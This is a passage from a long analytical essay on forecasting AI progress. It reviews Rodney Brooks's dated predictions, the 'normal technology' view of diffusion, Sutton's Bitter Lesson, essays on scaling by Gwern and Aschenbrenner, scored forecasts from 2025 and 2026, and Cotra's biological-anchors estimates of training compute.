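A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction comes true however slow progress is. Of the 53 dates in the three tables, 42 are lower bounds of this kind, 36 of them NET and six NIML ("not in my lifetime"). For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, so the prediction counts as correct even though he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic".

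In July 2026 Brooks judged seven predictions before their dates had passed. He scored the six with NET dates in his favor and the seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, as too optimistic. The early verdicts are reasonable, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong about taxis. But a forecaster who had written NET 2050 for the same six events would have scored just as well.

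Brooks was nevertheless taking a risk in 2018, since many people then thought he was very pessimistic. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Cautious dates were much better predictions than these.

Brooks seems to treat his dates partly as best guesses, not only as lower bounds. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one, although a delay can't prove a "no earlier than" date wrong. As best guesses, the dates suggest that he was too optimistic about physical machines and that robots may spread even more slowly than his model implies.

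The taxi predictions depend on what counts as driverless. In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted event but fall short of what companies had promised. Waymo's cars get instructions from remote staff, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. But when he scored the 50-city prediction in July 2026, he relaxed his definition to allow services with remote operators. This didn't affect the result, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. Under the same definition, his prediction of "no earlier than 2032" missed by about eight years. His remaining defense is that Waymo still doesn't let passengers choose any destination they like. In August it left him somewhere other than his house after he spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. The remote staff affect Waymo's costs, and therefore how fast it can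 expand, but passengers may hardly notice them.

His predictions about the end of deep learning are less informative. In a post published on January 1, 2018, he predicted that academics would be complaining about its limits by 2017, and noted that they already were. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over, but journalists can write such stories whether or not the method is failing.

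The "next big thing" prediction did concern the technology itself. Brooks got the date of a breakthrough right, and he correctly expected that the important papers already existed. The one that introduced the transformer had appeared in 2017. But his table specifies something beyond deep learning, and large language models are deep neural networks. Brooks himself describes them as built on such networks with many more layers.

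Brooks may have judged his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. He scored it as too optimistic because language models lacked a lasting memory beyond the current conversation. Some chatbots could already save notes from earlier conversations by then, so the score depends on how much memory one requires. Overall, his model has been most accurate for machines that must work in streets and houses, and least accurate for software delivered through a web page.

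### The argument from steam

Brooks (2026) also makes an argument about invention, retelling the history of steam power in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. From 1712 steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later a far more efficient design let them run factories, and in time they powered riverboats, trains and, from about 1838, profitable ocean crossings. The steam turbine of 1884 generated electricity. Steam then lost out to other ways of powering cars, and it never suited airplanes. By about 1900 it had stopped solving new problems, although many power stations still depend on it.

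Brooks concludes that nobody should bet on today's most successful methods, neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), to solve every problem. He had already disputed the AI researcher Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computing win in the end. He says nobody knows when the current methods will stop producing progress.

The argument therefore gives a reason to expect the trend to bend at some point, but it doesn't help predict when. Steam lasted 188 years from its first use at scale. The same span would end in 2131 if counted from the first model of a neuron in 1943, and in 2200 if counted from the success of deep learning in 2012. Steam's span would also be much shorter if the turbine, which works quite differently from a piston engine, counted as a new technique.

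Kurzweil drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar history. He accepted that each technology reaches its limits, but expected a successor to continue the exponential growth. The two men differ over whether the successor will be ready in time. Brooks thinks new technologies need decades of work before they are practical, so researchers should already be developing replacements for neural networks. Steam's replacements were ready, since gasoline and electric cars appeared at the same time as steam cars, and transport kept improving after 1900. If AI follows that pattern, its methods will change without a long pause in progress.

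### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller account of diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into invention (new methods such as language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

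Each stage also needs its own measure. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs invention with benchmarks and innovation with uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure society's later adaptation. A record benchmark score is evidence of invention, but only weak evidence of how many firms will reorganize their work.

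In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they later named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the later stages are slowed by the need to build products, change how organizations work and deal with regulation. They make an exception for misuse. A criminal who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for a large organization to adopt it, so some harms can arrive as soon as AI becomes capable of them, while most benefits have to wait for adoption.

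In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks on its effects. They think too few people take both seriously. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They then ask whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster.

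In the two-clock model, policy can then shorten diffusion time. Brooks treats it as close to a constant, "essentially a human lifetime" for a whole economy. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake in all his examples. That doesn't answer the question, because the average wait could be falling even if every technology he listed was slow.

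### Adoption so far

Adoption of generative AI looks fast if one counts users but slow if one counts work hours. Narayanan's 2025 slides report that 40 percent of American adults were using it less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. If wide use means that many people have tried something and kept using it, Brooks's figure of 20 years for software is far too long. But the same slides report that generative AI was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

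The slides also give a labor productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is exactly a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the estimate in effect rests on the assumption that people get 25 percent more done in an hour when they use AI. The estimate is not a measured rise in the economy's output.

The share of work hours that involve AI can be projected with an S-curve. If the ratio of work hours with AI to work hours without it doubles every year from 2025, AI would be part of half of all work hours in five to eight years. If the ratio grows 38 percent a year, like the Falcon 9 launches, reaching half would take 10 to 16 years. The slowest case reaches the halfway point in about 2041, which is close to Brooks's 20 years counted from ChatGPT's release, and the others reach it well before. At the halfway point, the same assumed gain of 25 percent would make labor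 productivity 12.5 percent higher than without AI. That is a large effect, but spread over years it could be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic growth.

Waymo's revenue was also small, at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, when the company was considering a stock-market listing at around $100 billion, nearly 300 times as much. That valuation makes sense only if the fleet grows enormously. Brooks thinks inflated promises help attract such investment.

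In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with their view that AI affects jobs slowly. Thompson noted that GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures count against predictions of mass unemployment by then. They are weak evidence about the years ahead, because AI would have had little effect on them so far whether it will spread slowly or has only just become good enough to spread quickly.

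News about capability is weaker evidence still. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025 and moved toward the "normal technology" view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told them they might have misunderstood that view. Their thesis concerns how capability turns into economic and social effects, so a weak model doesn't confirm it and, by the same reasoning, a brilliant one doesn't refute it. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to outdo experts within a few years and offices to look much the same for a decade after that.

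But invention and adoption affect each other. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption would also slow invention. Self-driving companies, for example, improved their cars partly by putting them on the road. The argument is most convincing for work whose results are hard to check. A program can practice mathematics or coding without customers, because a computer can verify the answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and its results on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

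Influence in the other direction could be stronger. If AI systems take over AI research, invention could speed up greatly once just a few companies adopt them, and those companies' staff are already among the most eager users. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would not prevent this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts this limit and argues that the framework applies "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes future effects unlike past ones.

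The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, AI could do much of the work that makes diffusion slow, such as building products and redesigning firms. Competitors could start new firms around AI instead of waiting for old ones to change. Some delays would remain, since patients in a drug trial would take just as long to show whether a treatment works. But Brooks's 20 and 50 years come from a period when people had to do all the work of adoption, so a forecaster who expects AI to do most of it has good reason to use shorter times.

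## "The Bitter Lesson" and the essays on scaling

Many people who work on AI took their model of its progress from short essays. The best known, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is less than two pages long and contains almost no numbers. Later writers added rates and dates to the same idea, which made it possible to check.

Sutton starts from the falling price of computing. Most researchers work as if the computing available to them will stay the same, which is nearly true over a single project, so the obvious way to get better results is to write human knowledge of the problem into the program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use any amount of it overtake the hand-built ones. He names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

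He supports this with four histories. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding the game's special structure. In Go, researchers also first tried to avoid search, and succeeded only when they combined it with programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or cylinders, but modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

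The formula for years to a milestone can be applied to this argument. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general one that uses 100 times the compute. If compute per dollar rises 1.49× a year and budgets stay fixed, the general program catches up in about 11.5 years. If training compute grows 5× a year, as it has for leading language models, it catches up in less than three years, which is shorter than many doctoral projects.

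Sutton predicts that general methods will win "in the long run", but he gives no rate or date, and he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The lesson is little help in predicting timing, since in his own examples computers mastered Go about 20 years after chess. He also doesn't claim that computing power alone is enough, because somebody still has to find a method that can use it. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the historical record but asks which problems it covers. DeLong (2025) suggests in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that there may be a new and different bitter lesson to learn beyond some boundary.

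### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times as large as GPT-2 and very similar in design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built that ability in. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took this as evidence that, once researchers have a design that scales, they can get ever more sophisticated behavior by training larger networks on more data.

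The essay also explains why predicting text might produce intelligence. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and people need only about 0.7. The late gains are small but hard to achieve. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, yet the model has to keep track of which person is which. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore need much of what people know.

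Gwern had never found this argument convincing by itself, because it doesn't show that training can get that far with the text and computing that exist. GPT-3 mattered because its error stayed on a curve that OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models:

**loss = 2.57 × (training compute)^−0.048**

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and compute is measured in petaflop/s-days (10^15 operations a second for a day). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10 percent. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73, and a model with a thousand times as much compute would reach 1.24.

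Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3. The two models' losses seem to be in different units, since 3.3 is a base-2 logarithm and OpenAI's formula uses natural logarithms. In natural units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. The correction strengthens his argument, because the next thousandfold increase in compute would then improve the loss about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

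Gwern could not say what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who could, because the curve predicts loss and nobody had a formula for converting loss into abilities. He misjudged how companies would respond to GPT-3. He thought that few organizations would change their research because of it, and that Google Brain and DeepMind lacked the conviction to compete. Two years later he reported that both were making scaling a priority.

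### Counting orders of magnitude

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the scaling argument to forecast AI progress through 2027. His essay series *Situational Awareness* opens with the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, in which he counts orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. He describes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a jump from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. If effective compute grew as much again by the end of 2027, he expected another jump of the same size, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher.

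He counts two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. A third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", covers changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using software tools. He left it out of the total because it is hard to measure. One survey he cites found that, on many benchmarks, such techniques typically improved results as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would.

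The last column below starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and applies Epoch AI's annual growth rates of 5× for training compute and 6× to 10× for algorithmic progress. The figures are orders of magnitude, except in the last row.

| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Estimate for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 2.6 |
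| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | 5.5 to 6.3 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent | Agents in wide use |

On these estimates, effective compute passed his best guess during 2026, more than a year early. The result for training compute is more reliable, although it projects a trend and doesn't measure any particular model. The result for algorithmic progress means little because the estimates are so uncertain.

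His best guess is also loosely worked out. Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year each add up to 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) over the "four years" he mentions. They reach nearly 5 (a factor of about 100,000) only over the full 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

Unhobbling went much as Aschenbrenner described. In 2024 he complained that models couldn't use a computer and mostly answered without reasoning first. He expected a modest amount of reinforcement learning to let them work on a problem for far longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent in about a year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. He also complained that models lacked long-term memory, which has proved harder to fix.

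Aschenbrenner expects compute to grow much more slowly after the early 2030s. Moore's law alone delivered only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, so most of the growth has come from higher spending. He thinks a $1 trillion computing cluster would be near the limit of what an economy could afford.

He therefore argues that people should spread their uncertainty about timing over orders of magnitude of compute rather than years. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs anywhere from 0 to 20 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely. If developers cover 5 of those orders by the end of 2027, the chance of reaching human-level AI by then is 25 percent. If growth later fell to the pace of Moore's law, each further decade would add only 5 to 7.5 percentage points. This example exaggerates the slowdown, because algorithms would still improve, but it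 explains how someone can think human-level AI will probably arrive either soon or much later.

### Objections to the lesson

Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in a 2019 post called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolution into vision networks because they knew that an object stays the same when it moves across an image. He thought learning methods had shifted human ingenuity to designing networks and preparing data, without reducing the need for it. He also wanted comparisons between methods to include the full cost of each solution, including electricity and computers that only large companies could afford.

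The first point is right, and Sutton partly concedes it when he mentions convolution. But a single design can be used for thousands of tasks, unlike knowledge of chess openings, which is useful only for chess. The argument about cost would have been a good reason to expect progress to stall if budgets had stayed near 2019 levels. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, which Gwern called expensive for machine learning but cheap for a government or a large company, and companies have since spent far more.

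In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, March 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that might stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Aschenbrenner notes that it overcame obstacles Marcus had identified after GPT-3 came out.

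Marcus's forecasts have had a mixed record since then. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would succeed in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. His general warning about scaling laws remains sound, but forecasters can't use it to predict when they will fail.

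After GPT-3, the LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. This failed badly as a forecast of what language models would do, but it is harder to judge as a claim about size alone, because developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the same time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. Yet time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

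Sutton raised a different doubt in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommended in "The Bitter Lesson", but they get most of their ability by imitating human writing. He saw this as another way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

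Developers have moved some way in that direction with reinforcement learning. Whether this confirms the original lesson depends partly on definitions. If language models keep improving, their supporters can credit computation, and if another method replaces them, Sutton can say that language models relied too heavily on human knowledge. Because his lesson fits both outcomes, a forecaster can't use it to predict which will happen.

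### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, including his own March 2025 essay, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

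| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Time horizon at 80 percent reliability reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
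| Todd, August 2025 | 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
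| Heads of AI companies | Events they expected within six months | Usually took 6 to 18 months |

In his 2025 essay, Todd predicted the mechanisms of AI progress better than the numbers. He said four drivers (larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the model) would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He judges about three of his forecasts for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too slow. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic curve it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

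The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent for a solution by the end of 2027. One forecaster listed in *2025 in AI predictions* gave 60 percent for 2025 alone. That forecast was wrong by nine months, while the median researcher was wrong by 28 years.

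Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This pattern fits a model like Brooks's, in which invention and diffusion proceed at different rates, except that revenue rose much faster than you would expect from such a model.

Forecasts of 2025 benchmark results erred in both directions, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong a claim for those benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (62 against 82 percent) and too high on a test of software repairs (88 against 80.9 percent). But the respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Even they expected OpenAI, Anthropic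 and xAI to have only $16 billion in combined revenue, and the total reached $30.4 billion.

The results of an older Metaculus forecasting tournament also support only part of Todd's conclusion. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. Raising every forecast in response to Todd's results could therefore introduce new errors. Forecasts can also overestimate the overall pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to 75 percent.

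### Why Patel changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains which part of his model changed when he revised his forecast, which essayists rarely do. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

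One reason was direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year before, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

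The other reason was mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which they can test. Much of AI research consists of persistently trying combinations of known ideas, which AI is already good at.

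In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still believes this, and he still thinks it is wrong to look at a current model and conclude that it can automate all office jobs. But he no longer thinks AI must overcome this weakness before it can automate AI research.

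In the simple model, his revision adds a closer milestone after which growth speeds up. With a gap of 1,000,000 and tenfold yearly growth, expert-level AI in every field is six years away. If AI takes over AI research after two years and raises growth to 100× a year, the total wait falls to four years. If it instead fits four years of progress into one, the total falls to three. Mathematics is evidence about when the first milestone will come, but much weaker evidence about how much growth will then speed up.

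In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the idea that AI research is so easy to divide into well-defined tasks. He compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI on their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real horizons doubled every 135 days, this gap would mean a delay of about two years. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the delay may be getting longer.

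The researcher Ege Erdil agrees with Patel about some of the risk but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent.

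Frequent revisions can also come from noisy data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low, because a new model had scored about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the score alone was weak evidence. It was stronger evidence when combined with the previous record of about five hours, set two and a half months earlier.

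### Essays as evidence

Essays are useful for describing a mechanism before there is much data on it. Gwern explained why scaling might continue when, by his account, few researchers took much notice of GPT-3, and Aschenbrenner described the gains from longer reasoning before any company sold a model built for it. A forecaster can take the mechanism from an essay and get its growth rate from other sources.

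The examples are a weaker guide, because essayists choose them. Sutton's four successes all come from problems with clear scores and either plenty of recorded examples or a game that a program could play against itself. Household robotics has neither advantage, and he doesn't discuss it. A fairer test would be to list the open problems of 1990 and record which methods, if any, have solved each one.

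Essayists also tend to be vague about how inputs translate into capabilities, which is the step that matters most. Aschenbrenner measures inputs in orders of magnitude but outputs in school years, and his count doesn't show that 5 more orders of magnitude would take a model from the level of a high-schooler to that of a researcher. Few essays give a range for such guesses, and people who do give ranges make them too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90 percent intervals on questions about AI's future, and for one question, no possible outcome would fall within more than half of the intervals.

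Readers mostly remember the essays that came true. Suppose 100 people publish confident forecasts. Ten have real insight and a 60 percent chance of being right, and the other 90 have a 20 percent chance. On average, 6 insightful writers and 18 lucky ones will be right, so three quarters of the essays that look prophetic were lucky. Panels such as the one Todd joined avoid this problem by recording every member's forecast before anyone knows the answer. They also record when members change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups on that panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

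## Biological anchors: neuroscience as a yardstick for computing needs

Aschenbrenner could count the orders of magnitude of compute that AI developers add each year, but he could not show how many human-level AI requires. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had tried to estimate that number from facts about brains. She asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Brains are an existing example of general intelligence, so she used the computation that went into producing a brain as a guide to what a machine might need.

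### How fast a brain computes

After consulting more than 30 experts, Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, compared four methods to estimate the brain's computing speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting events at synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 events a second. At 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per event, that is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He finds the arguments for a lower estimate somewhat stronger than those for a higher one.

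Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina gets less weight, because the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells also imply higher figures than the synapse count does. Nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes, which weakens estimates based on that region.

Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much information brain cells send each other.

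Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software, and that a requirement above 10^21 is unlikely (under 10 percent). A chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 performed 10^14 FLOP per second, so ten of them would have reached 10^15. Training a system can take far more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

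### Six ways to count the training of a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be able to run a mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020. Her simplest answer, the lifetime anchor, treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

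**10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

That was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system from 2019. Cotra thought the figure was far too low. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play, but neither came close to general intelligence. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to learn. She therefore raised the median to 10^27.

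She then raised it again, to 10^28, because if 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have spent the money already and earned a fortune. This adjustment has held up so far. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the leading models of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and their impact was not comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computing in all the nervous systems that ever lived. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that at any moment there were 10^21 animals alive, each with the nervous system of a nematode (a tiny worm) doing 10,000 operations a second. That makes 10^25 operations a second and 10^41 in total. One second of evolution therefore took more computing than all of AlphaStar's training. Cotra thinks engineers could probably use less computing than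 evolution did, since natural selection used huge populations and very noisy signals of success.

Between these two lie the neural network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight. They assume a model of about the brain's size and estimate how much practice it would need:

**training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples**

Cotra allows the model ten times the brain's speed, or 10^16 FLOP per second, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Judging by today's networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers), slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. She expects it to need 1,700 × N^0.8 training examples, where N is the number of parameters, which comes to 6.5 × 10^14.

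Cotra's largest uncertainty is the length of each example, which she calls the effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. Learning to run a company might need years of experience before the results are clear. The formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP with a horizon of 32 seconds and 2 × 10^38 with a horizon of a year. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians are up to 20 times lower than these figures.

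Her best argument for long horizons is that evolution selected people for their ability to learn over months and years, and a model may need similar selection. But developers may be able to use shorter horizons by having models imitate experts, rewarding good intermediate steps, or breaking a long problem into short ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes, although its training horizon was about two minutes.

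In practice a model would learn from a mixture of horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Suppose horizons range from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps. If 80 percent of the examples are at the shortest horizon, 80 percent of the rest are at the next, and so on, the average is 15 minutes. If 80 percent is replaced by 20 percent at each step, the average is 4.4 years.

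The last anchor is the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Perhaps a model needs only one parameter per byte, each trained with long-horizon examples. Cotra was doubtful, because the mouse genome is about the same size. On this theory, a model that learned new video games as well as a person might have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, but nobody had managed to build one.

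| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

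The weights are Cotra's judgment, and she expected readers to choose others.

The brain's speed affects the forecast date less than the choice of horizon does. The speed enters the neural network calculation twice, because a faster brain implies a larger model, and a larger model needs more examples. If the true speed is 10^17 instead of 10^15, the training requirement rises by a factor of about 4,000. That delays the forecast date by 6.5 years if effective compute grows 3.6× a year, and by 3.5 years if it grows 10.7×. At the slower rate, the choice between the shortest and longest horizons changes the date by 16 years.

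### From compute to a date

Cotra then estimated when anybody could afford these amounts of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year after 2025, and more slowly once spending reaches that limit.

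The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2040 with her more aggressive inputs and 2090 with her conservative ones. In 2022, she moved her own median to 2040.

### What went wrong

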